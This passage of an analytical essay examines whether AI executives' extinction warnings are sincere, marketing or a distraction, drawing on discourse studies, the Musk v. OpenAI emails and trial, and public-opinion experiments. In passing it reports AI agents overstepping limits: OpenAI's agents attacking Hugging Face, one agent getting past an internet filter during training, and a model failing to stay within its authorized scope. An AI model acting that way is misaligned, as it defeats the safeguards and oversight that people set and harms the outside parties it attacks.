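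Barkett concludes that the moves come more from the companies' position than from the two men's personalities. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals with different attitudes to risk, which gives them good reason to sound different, yet the essays share a structure. Barkett accepts that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of this. Barkett also thinks the executives were reassuring investors and regulators, but argues that the essays help to create the role of a trusted guardian of humanity's future, which the executives then fill.

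Barkett's sample of two essays is small and has no comparison group. I. J. Good did not run a company, but he also told readers that humanity's survival depended on a machine he hoped somebody would build. If professors' essays about the future make the same four moves, then the moves are common to the genre and are weak evidence about AI companies.

Barkett's reading also seems to fit almost any wording. Barkett says Amodei's many doubts make him look reasonable and so add to his authority, while Altman's single sentence of doubt shows that "the prophet does not linger on doubt". Barkett does propose a test, which is that a real hedge narrows the claims that follow it. Amodei's five limits seem to pass, because he uses them to argue against people who expect a superintelligence to transform the world in days.

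### Counting the claims

Critical discourse analysts are often criticized for finding whatever their politics lead them to expect. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, tries to answer this criticism by counting. The "doctrine" is excessive trust that technology is superior at solving complicated social problems. From a list of 19 powerful executives and investors in AI, Pérez-Urbina chose the seven who had written most on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Suleyman, Google's Sundar Pichai, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. The study covers 14 texts, two by each, published between 2017 and 2025.

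Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences that supported or opposed the doctrine, counted them per thousand words, and gave the more forceful ones double weight. This gives each text a score for the doctrine (P) and a score against it (A), from which come two measures:

Adherence = P − A

Balance = the smaller of P and A, divided by P + A

In a 2,000-word text, six sentences that call technology the engine of progress and four that put efficiency first come to three and two per thousand words. Claims about progress count double, so together they contribute 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. If the writer's responses to worries about AI add 2 points for the doctrine and other sentences score 5 against it, Adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and Balance is 5 ÷ (10 + 5), or about 0.33. Balance runs from 0, when only one side appears, to 0.5, when both sides score the same. This writer favors technology but gives the other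 side a fair amount of room.

The main finding is that the elite is "not a monolithic bloc". The average text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the scores varied widely. Andreessen's two essays were extremely one-sided in its favor. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned heavily against it, and Suleyman's 2024 article on containing AI also leaned against it. Khosla was close to neutral in 2017 and strongly in favor by 2024, and Pichai went from slightly critical in 2020 to enthusiastic in 2025. Five of the seven authors had a higher Adherence score in their later text.

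Despite these differences, in ten of the 14 texts the author both promised a near-utopia and presented technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. In 13, the author admitted some risk but then offered a technical remedy, justified the risk or played it down. The exception was Andreessen, who admitted no risks in his manifesto.

Pérez-Urbina's study includes both of the essays that Barkett compares, but distinguishes between them. Altman's is among the most extreme in the collection, while Amodei's is an example of what Pérez-Urbina calls "Benign Techno-Optimism", which expects wonders from technology but holds that people and institutions must steer it. Both studies could be right, because two essays can share an outline and still differ in how much they concede. But Pérez-Urbina's result makes it harder to accept Barkett's view that Amodei's concessions make no real difference.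 Pérez-Urbina also suspects that the benign version might just be a more sophisticated way to keep the industry in charge.

The scoring can class people who fear superintelligence as believers in technology's supremacy. Each sentence that admits a risk subtracts one point from the adherence score, while each that proposes a technical remedy adds two. Suppose that, per thousand words, a researcher writes three sentences on how AI might kill everyone and three on technical work to prevent it. The researcher's adherence score is 6 − 3 = 3, which counts as belief. This could easily happen, because most alignment research is technical.

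The changes over time are also uncertain, because they rest on two texts per author and the occasion affects what people write. Amodei gave his 2023 remarks at a government summit on AI safety, where celebrating progress would have been out of place. Pérez-Urbina warns against reading such differences as changes of mind. The collection also leaves out Musk and Hassabis, who had published nothing long enough to qualify.

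### A fiction that organizes investment

Belsunces Gonçalves tries to explain how words like these bring in money. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilization at some indefinite date, which nobody can easily check, whereas ordinary hype surrounds a product that will soon succeed or disappoint. On this account AGI is a "sociotechnical fiction", an imagined thing that scientists and businesspeople treat as if it were real and that guides what they do. A fiction in this sense isn't necessarily a lie, and it can help to bring the imagined thing about.

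Venture capitalists often bet on long shots, as Thiel did with DeepMind, so a huge but doubtful payoff suits them. An investor who thinks OpenAI has a 2% chance of one day being worth $20 trillion can justify valuing it at $400 billion now, if they ignore how long the payoff might take. If the chance is really 0.2%, the same reasoning makes the company worth only $40 billion, but nobody can easily show which probability is right.

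Companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) also benefit from the vagueness of the term, because they can change what they mean by it, whereas a company developing insulin has to show that it works on diabetics. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on a financial definition, under which AGI arrives when it has generated at least $100 billion in profits. Meanwhile, investment pays for better models, whose visible successes make the promise of AGI more believable and attract more money.

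Belsunces Gonçalves sorts the uncertainties that keep this going into nine types. Four concern what AGI means, what it would be for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, rivalry between countries, human survival and ethics. Each leaves room for hopeful and frightening stories, and the frightening ones let executives present themselves as humanity's ethical guardians.

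The account of investment is convincing, but it fits successful technologies just as well. Investors in early aircraft and computer chips also paid for things that didn't yet work. To show that AGI is different, Belsunces Gonçalves has to assume that it isn't technically feasible, an assumption other researchers dispute. Some of the forecasts are also easier to check than the theory suggests, because they give dates in the near future. Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Hassabis has said it would begin to arrive in 2030.

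The paper's account of the politics is muddled in places. Belsunces Gonçalves puts Yudkowsky in a camp of free-market "cyberlibertarians" who are mostly hostile to democratic government, although Yudkowsky wants governments to shut the laboratories down. The paper also places the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause just after Altman's Senate testimony, but the call came almost two months earlier. This mistake makes the campaigners appear to have followed Altman's lead.

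### Who counts as an expert

After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, several writers complained that journalists were spreading warnings that serve as advertising for the industry. Prospect notes that the BBC interviewer who asked Hinton about the risk of extinction could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." It also complains that critics of the industry end up in a "sceptics box", if anyone listens to them at all. Emily Bender wants reporters to consult "many different kinds of expertise", presumably including that of people who study how technology affects workers and institutions.

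Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accuses the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody, and blames the technology industry for persuading journalists to "hyperventilate". Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in AI makes people less reliable commentators on it, and that most of their predictions have been wrong.

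Ball has a point about forecasts, but insiders often know things that outsiders can't. Much of what the public learned about cigarettes came from people and documents inside tobacco companies. Coxon was also criticizing companies he had left, so he probably wasn't trying to promote them. As for Bode's complaint, any reporter who announced that software had become aware was wrong, but the alarmists' argument depends only on a machine that plans well, whether or not it is aware.

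Journalists may also be credulous without industry influence. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute says reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Marisa Porto, who studies local news at the University of North Carolina, blames the constant release of new models, saying newsrooms rarely go back to check whether the last one worked or whether anybody used it. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic describes a swarming effect, in which reporters assume the whole world is discussing a subject because everyone they follow online is.

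Some people who distrust big companies take the warnings seriously. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) treats reports of AI's destructive power as a reason to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively".

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when the people who are supposed to control an industry end up serving it. A column on the technology site ITWeb accuses AI companies of a broad form of this, arguing that a company doesn't need to write the rules if it can influence which risks get attention and whose expertise counts. Companies that promise extraordinary machines can also become indispensable advisers on how to govern those machines.

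A narrower version is that big companies want expensive rules because small rivals can't afford to follow them. Andreessen made this argument in 2023 with an old story about Prohibition, in which Baptists wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers wanted the ban because they sold alcohol illegally. He cast people sincerely worried about AI as the Baptists and certain chief executives as the bootleggers. In September 2026 the investor David Sacks, who heads Trump's council of science advisers, made a similar charge against Anthropic and OpenAI. Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, apparently a translated Fox News column, reports that he told them to stop pretending their wish to slow down was purely altruistic. It also reports that critics suspect the two companies want rules that would preserve their lead.

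The question of who benefits also applies to Andreessen and Sacks. They have money in technology too, and an investor in smaller AI companies has an obvious reason to oppose rules that favor the largest.

The record of what companies have asked for is mixed. Altman's proposal for licenses fits the narrow version. Amodei's request that the government exempt AI companies from antitrust law so that they can agree to slow down also fits it, because competitors who agree to limit production usually do so to raise prices. However, any coordinated slowdown would need such an exemption, whatever its motives. In June 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI law. That fits the broad version, in which companies influence the rules to suit themselves, but not the narrow one, in which they want heavy rules to crush their rivals.

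Talk of superintelligent machines can also make it harder to hold companies responsible. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that stories about AI influence what people consider regulating, and that describing a program as an agent that makes decisions draws attention away from the organization that built or deployed it. Rehak's view that every current system is a narrow tool has become harder to defend, but the argument about responsibility doesn't depend on it. ITWeb similarly objects to the phrase "gone rogue" because people gave the system its permissions and access. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a reader who pictured an escaping superintelligence might forget to ask who at OpenAI had set up the test.

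### Selling a danger

ITWeb compares AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, which fought rules that would have cost them money. But tobacco companies told the public that cigarettes were safe, and the oil company ITWeb cites made public statements that contradicted its internal climate projections. AI executives have done the opposite, publicly agreeing that their product might cause human extinction, which would be a strange way to attract investors. Amodei worried instead that talking about AI's benefits would sound like salesmanship. In "Machines of Loving Grace", he explains that he had avoided the subject partly because companies that discuss it "can come off like propagandists".

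Critics answer that frightening forecasts about AI also advertise its power, since a machine that could defeat humanity could presumably also handle business tasks such as accounting. Prospect says technologists imply that AI is so dangerous because it is the product of their special genius. Warnings of danger also make a careful company look necessary. ITWeb complains that AI firms first asked for money to cure diseases and solve the climate crisis, and that the dangers have now "become another reason to ask for more money".

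The critics' case is stronger because the risk of extinction, unlike most dangers, doesn't reduce a company's value compared with other investments, at least until governments act on it. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone and a 90% chance that shares in an AI company will triple. If everyone dies, government bonds are worthless too, so an investor who thinks only about returns should ignore extinction when choosing between the two, and buy the shares.

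So warnings may hurt a company less than one would expect, but that doesn't show that they help. Companies that avoid them also do very well. Nvidia has grown enormously rich under Jensen Huang, who calls talk of the singularity made up, and Zuckerberg found billions for a superintelligence that he described mainly as a friendly assistant. The studies by Barkett and Pérez-Urbina are also better evidence about promises than about warnings. The two essays that Barkett compares are overwhelmingly hopeful, and most of the writers Pérez-Urbina studied became more enthusiastic during a period of heavy investment in AI. If fear were the industry's best sales pitch, one would expect executives trying to raise money to have used it more.

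Studying a text can show how its author built it, but not whether readers believed it, as both Barkett and Pérez-Urbina acknowledge. Researchers have separately tested how warnings of extinction affect an audience. To find out whether such warnings attract investment, someone would have to show investors the same business plan with and without the warning and see which version they would rather fund. Legislators' response is easier to see. Within weeks of the warnings of September 2026, members of Congress had proposed a ban on superintelligence, a result no company would have wanted from its advertising.

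## Do they believe it? Private records and costly conduct

People who warn of extinction may be sincere even if their warnings help to sell AI. In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for abandoning the non-profit they had founded together. The case made public many of the founders' private emails and parts of Brockman's diary. Sincerity can be roughly tested against these papers and against what the companies did in 2026, when caution began to work against their interests.

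If the founders believe what they say about superintelligence, they should say it in private too, and sometimes act on it even when that reduces profit. If the talk is only marketing, they should do neither. But they could also believe it sincerely, partly because it suits them. Private talk can't rule out this kind of motivated belief, because people who held it would talk about the danger in private too. A better sign of it is that the danger seems worst to them whenever somebody else is in charge.

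### What the founders told each other

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. He therefore thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a non-profit but pay its staff like a start-up if the project worked. He also promised to "aggressively support all regulation". Two hours later Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation", according to the court documents in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

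Altman's private message is consistent with his blog, where he had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity that February. But he was writing to a rich man who already feared AI and whose help he wanted, so the email may have been a sales pitch even though it was private.

Messages between people who had already joined are better evidence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong, includes an exchange from January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch. Someone had warned Musk that publishing all of OpenAI's research might make the world less safe, and had linked to a post on Scott Alexander's blog. Sutskever replied that the post was about a hard takeoff. He wrote that if one happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open publication would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He concluded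 that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, although sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup."

This is the closest the founders came to admitting that they said things for effect, but it was about their openness, not the danger. They discussed a hard takeoff as a real possibility that should change their plans.

They thought about their image in other ways too. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't, and in the end gave about $38 million. In January 2018 Brockman told him that "the moral high ground" was OpenAI's biggest tool. In the same email he said he wanted more work on safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that he expected OpenAI to solve the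 problem in broad strokes within three years. Brockman was trying to keep a donor who was threatening to leave, so he had a reason to sound high-minded. But appealing to safety would have been an odd way to win Musk over if neither man had believed in the danger.

Some founders also gave up money. OpenAI first offered its researchers $175,000 a year, plus shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, while one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. OpenAI was then a non-profit with no shares of its own, so the researchers had no obvious way to get rich from its success. They may have cared more about interesting work and good colleagues than about saving the world, but marketing doesn't explain why they gave up the money.

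Both sides in the lawsuit chose which messages to publish. One reader of the compilation also suspects that powerful people discuss power by phone to avoid leaving a record. Still, each side's lawyers had good reason to look for cynicism in the other's papers. They found ambition, distrust and a strong interest in money, but no founder dismisses AGI as hype in any of the emails in the compilation.

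### Rivals and machines

In February 2016 Brockman asked Musk how much OpenAI should pay new recruits, and Musk told him to pay whatever it took. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he added. He said it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He didn't explain whether he meant a machine's mind or Hassabis's.

By the summer of 2017 the founders had decided they needed far more money, and began negotiating over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI (2024), which was then defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, he demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Musk's own email of 13 September was milder, saying that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. He wrote that the board might grow to sixteen members if it really ended up "deciding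 the fate of the world".

A week later Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He warned that the plan could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", although OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". He and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, so they thought it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead. Sutskever also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop paying until they firmly committed to stay.

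The dictator in this email is a person, who would need a machine that obeyed him, whereas alarmists fear a machine that obeys nobody. The founders sometimes wrote about that fear, as Sutskever had in 2016, and their draft announcement of a for-profit arm in 2019 mentions machines "pursuing goals misspecified by their operator". But they wrote much more often about Google, DeepMind and one another. They also worried about China. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's plans for AI and predicted that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work.

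The emails are strong evidence that the founders expected AGI and thought it would bring enormous power, because people don't suffer extreme stress about losing a race to build something they consider impossible. The emails are weaker evidence that the founders feared nobody could control AGI.

Fear of a rival can also lead people to conclusions that suit them. In early 2018 Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was on a path to "certain failure" against Google. He then forwarded a suggestion from Andrej Karpathy, who worked for him at Tesla, that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use its revenue for funding. Musk agreed that Tesla was OpenAI's only hope.

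Sutskever and Brockman had noticed something similar in themselves. In their September email they admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions. They hadn't pressed Musk about who would control AGI because they thought their own shares were good enough. They also wrote that, if the project succeeded, these talks would prove to have been the highest-stakes conversation the world had seen, so believing in AGI evidently hadn't protected them from motivated reasoning.

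### Brockman's diary

Brockman wrote his diary for himself, so it is less likely than the emails to contain a sales pitch. While considering Musk's terms in 2017, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) dates the entry to September, while Local News Matters, a Bay Area news service, dates it to August. He thought accepting the terms would "nuke" both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics". In November he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. Brockman then wrote that if they turned OpenAI into a company three months later, "it was a lie".

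OpenAI objects in *The truth Elon left out* that Musk cherry-picked snippets of Greg Brockman's notes that look very different in context. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who sent the case to trial, thought a reader could take the notes as a sign that Brockman intended to deceive Musk, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026).

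The diary is good evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich and that his conscience troubled him, but not that he thought AGI was a fantasy, since anyone who hopes to earn a billion dollars from a technology presumably expects it to work. The published extracts contain little about dangerous machines, but this is weak evidence that he wasn't worried about them, because Musk's lawyers were looking for broken promises about the non-profit.

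At the trial Brockman agreed that he had put no money into the company and that his stake was worth close to $30 billion. He said a billion would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, Brockman conceded that he hadn't.

### The trial

Musk told the jury in Oakland in April 2026 that AI "could kill us all", according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he argued the only way to prevent this was to keep AI away from anyone trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, spent hours suggesting that Musk worried more about AI whenever somebody else controlled it.

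Joshua Achiam, who joined OpenAI in 2017 and worked on safety, described a 2018 staff meeting at which Musk explained why he was leaving the board, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. In Achiam's account, Musk said he was unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own. Achiam told him that a race to AGI was unsafe, and Musk called him a "jackass".

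Musk denied this, according to The Verge Today, and Achiam is not a neutral witness, because he owns more than $10 million of OpenAI's shares. But his colleagues had given him a small trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety", which is some evidence that something like this happened.

Musk's later conduct fits Savitt's suggestion too. In February 2023 he texted Altman that "the fate of civilization is at stake". The next month he signed the pause letter and, according to OpenAI's chronology, started xAI. But he had also given OpenAI $38 million in donations that entitled him to no profit. He probably believes the danger is real and thinks it is greatest at other people's companies.

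Savitt's clients are open to the same charge. Altman testified that AGI shouldn't be under the control of any one person, "no matter how good their intents are". But Fortune (2025) reported that in 2023 OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told staff she wasn't comfortable with him leading them to AGI, and Sutskever said Altman shouldn't have "the finger on the button". Altman had distrusted Google, Sutskever had distrusted Musk, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they distrusted its approach to safety. Nearly all of them later started or ran their own companies.

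Motivated belief would produce this pattern, but so would a sincere belief that the builder's character matters. Sutskever risked his position when he helped the board remove Altman, although he said within days that he regretted it. Still, the builders can't all have been right that the technology was safest with them.

The verdict didn't settle any of this. Gonzalez Rogers barred Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, from discussing catastrophe or extinction. When Molo insisted that the risk was real, she answered, "I believe that you believe that," and called it ironic that his client was developing the same technology, Piedmont Exedra reports. On 18 May the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The limit was three years, and the jurors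 didn't rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, thought the trial had exposed the founders' real motive. "It's power," he said in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*. He may be right, but founders who want power over AGI could also believe their own claims about how powerful it will be.

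### Pauses and a shelved release

Executives lose nothing by saying they are afraid, but stopping work costs money and lets rivals catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

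In September one of OpenAI's agents got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools. Days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

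These decisions seem to contradict the idea that talk about superintelligence never requires any sacrifice from the speakers. But they all came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI faced possible lawsuits and a Senate inquiry, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its managers would have had good reason to stop even if they had never heard of superintelligence. A model that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, since few businesses would want to give it their passwords.

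The timing supports this explanation. One might expect people who thought AI would endanger humanity to stop before an accident, when a model's abilities reached some agreed level. OpenAI had such levels. On 1 September it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking, and two days later it began releasing the model, with restrictions on the most dangerous uses.

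The August pause was also a fairly small sacrifice. At METR's figure of 3.6 months for each doubling of task length, a company that stopped completely for two weeks would fall about 9% behind, and OpenAI stopped only part of its work. Shelving a finished model was probably a bigger sacrifice. None of this is strong evidence that the companies feared extinction, but they were at least responding to what their machines had done, whereas the founders' emails were mostly about rivals.

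Altman and Musk gave up even less by endorsing Amodei's September call to "pace the frontier," since neither committed to slowing down alone. Critics who worry about regulatory capture point out that a joint slowdown might also protect the companies already in the lead. Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators is better evidence of belief, because evaluators can find things that embarrass the company, but its value depends on how much the company lets them publish.

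### Pledges, racing and lobbying

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A cynic would say that the pledge was marketing and that Anthropic withdrew it once it might require a sacrifice. A builder would reply that a careful company that stops alone lets a careless one take the lead. Both explanations fit the decision equally well. Either way, whether Anthropic will stop now depends partly on how close its rivals are, as well as on how dangerous its own models are.

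In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a similar promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. The suggested trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI can avoid keeping this promise by denying that any rival is value-aligned. It came closest to keeping it during Altman's brief removal in 2023, when it met Anthropic to discuss a merger, a meeting confirmed at the trial.

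The race continued after Amodei published his essay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later, and a week after that Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Russell had told the court that the enormous value of AGI gives companies a reason to be first and may make safety "a secondary consideration". He agreed that this would also apply to Musk if Musk's companies were developing AGI. People who are sincerely afraid can be caught in such a race, so racing by itself doesn't show that they are pretending.

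Lobbying is a better test of belief, because someone who races only because others do should welcome a law that slows everyone down. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophes. OpenAI opposed it and Musk supported it. After legislators made changes that Anthropic wanted, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

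Altman promised Musk in 2015 that he would support all regulation, and in 2023 he asked senators for a licensing agency. But in 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". That year Brockman became an early backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI.

OpenAI said it opposed the Californian bill because safety rules should be national. A state law also can't slow down a Chinese laboratory, so a person who mainly fears China could oppose it sincerely. But the same worry about rivals could be used to justify opposing almost any rule short of a worldwide treaty, and it suits a company that wants to keep growing. Of all the evidence on OpenAI's leaders, this fits motivated belief best. Motivated belief explains Musk and Amodei less well, since they supported a bill that would have bound their own companies.

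On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. By then its agents had attacked Hugging Face and new rules looked likely anyway. A national law might also replace stricter state ones. Whether OpenAI supports a particular bill that would slow its own work will be better evidence than this call of what its leaders believe.

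## Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Many researchers who study the AI systems already in use think warnings of extinction, even sincere ones, do harm by taking attention away from more urgent problems. They say the neglected problems include wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing, fake pornographic images of real people, and the often traumatic work of labeling material that chatbots must not produce. Part of their complaint is a factual claim that researchers have begun to test.

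### The replies to the pause letter

The best-known version of the claim came within days of the pause letter of March 2023. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four did not welcome the citation, and in a reply published by Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023), they warned, "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse." They thought the letter left out the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

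Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) backed the four and called for regulation that protects people's rights now.

The letter included questions about propaganda and lost jobs, so it addressed present harms somewhat more than its critics suggested. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* accepted that AI posed real risks involving misinformation, labor, and safety, but objected to how the letter described them.

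A June 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", called warnings of extinction "fearmongering narratives" and likened them to "a magician's sleight of hand". It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine suits technology companies because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

These quotations appear in *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024), a reply by the philosopher Huw Price, who helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Jaan Tallinn. Price argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure in one launch out of 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price thinks Nature's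 editors could not have been sure enough that the danger was unreal to dismiss it.

Price's principle is a good answer to anyone who wants to drop the subject of extinction. But a critic could accept the principle and still think extinction gets too much attention. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* explains how this might happen. People and institutions can attend to only so much, and they take cues from one another about what matters, so one dramatic subject can push out the rest. Whether it does may differ between voters, legislators and the foundations that pay for research.

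### What the public worries about

The best evidence on how the public responds comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments they ran between February and June 2024, with a total of 10,800 participants. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. A second group read about harms AI causes now, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

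Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the main effects of reading about existential risk.

| What participants rated | Scale | First measured | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
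| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

If the warnings distracted people, the figures for present harms should be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, testing them all at the standard 5% level would be expected to produce three or four apparent effects by chance, so they corrected for this. After the correction, the drop of 0.42 just misses statistical significance. The only other figures in the table that reach it are the two in the top row and the +0.18.

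The drop also did not reappear in June, when more people took part, though the June experiment was not an exact repeat because all its participants were American and half of those in May were British. The drop in May may have been a contrast effect, since losing a job sounds less serious just after a story about the end of humanity, even to someone who cares about jobs as much as before.

The June experiment found no effect, but it could have missed a small one. By a calculation from the published figures, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on either ten-point scale is unlikely. Even after reading about extinction, participants rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought the present harms more likely.

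One limit of the experiments is that participants saw only five headlines in one sitting, far less than they would see in months of news. They could also give every danger the highest rating, whereas a newspaper has to choose what to put on its front page. In the earlier experiments Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank risks and sign a petition, which comes closer to a real choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings. All the participants answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when machines escaping control was still a hypothetical danger.

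Hoes claims no more than the results allow. In a University of Zurich press release, she says discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further and takes the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The post also complains that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, but adds that this at least suggests she was not trying to help the alarmists.

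*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible result from testing messages on 1,063 people. Some of the researchers work for organizations that want more public pressure on AI companies. The paper argues that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't picture themselves in the story. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If this is right, warnings of extinction are a poor way to distract people from those subjects.

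The evidence contradicts the claim that hearing about extinction makes the public worry less about present harms, but it doesn't rule out a slower effect from years of coverage.

### Journalists and legislators

Critics can reply that their main worry was always about institutions, rather than what individuals think after reading a headline. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the Zurich result is evidence against individuals being distracted, but says it leaves open who sets the agenda in institutions, whose expertise counts and what regulators look at. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. A survey experiment can't test this, because the experimenters choose what everybody reads, as an editor or a committee chairman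 would in ordinary life.

Research on news coverage only partly supports the critics. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes 2018 research on British media, which found that nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. This supports the complaint that companies have too much influence over the news. But the coverage was mostly positive, so fear of extinction can't have been the main reason other subjects got less attention.

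*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* compares more recent coverage in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Social, economic and environmental risks were the most common kind overall, but priorities differed between countries and between left- and right-leaning American outlets. Neither study covers September 2026, when Coxon's resignation put extinction in the headlines, and the balance of coverage may have been very different that month.

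The most detailed study of this question among American legislators is Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyzes six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, including the one at which Altman proposed licenses. Leach agrees with Gebru and Bender that the hearings neglected present harms, but the three ideas she blames do not include extinction. They are that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that America must lead.

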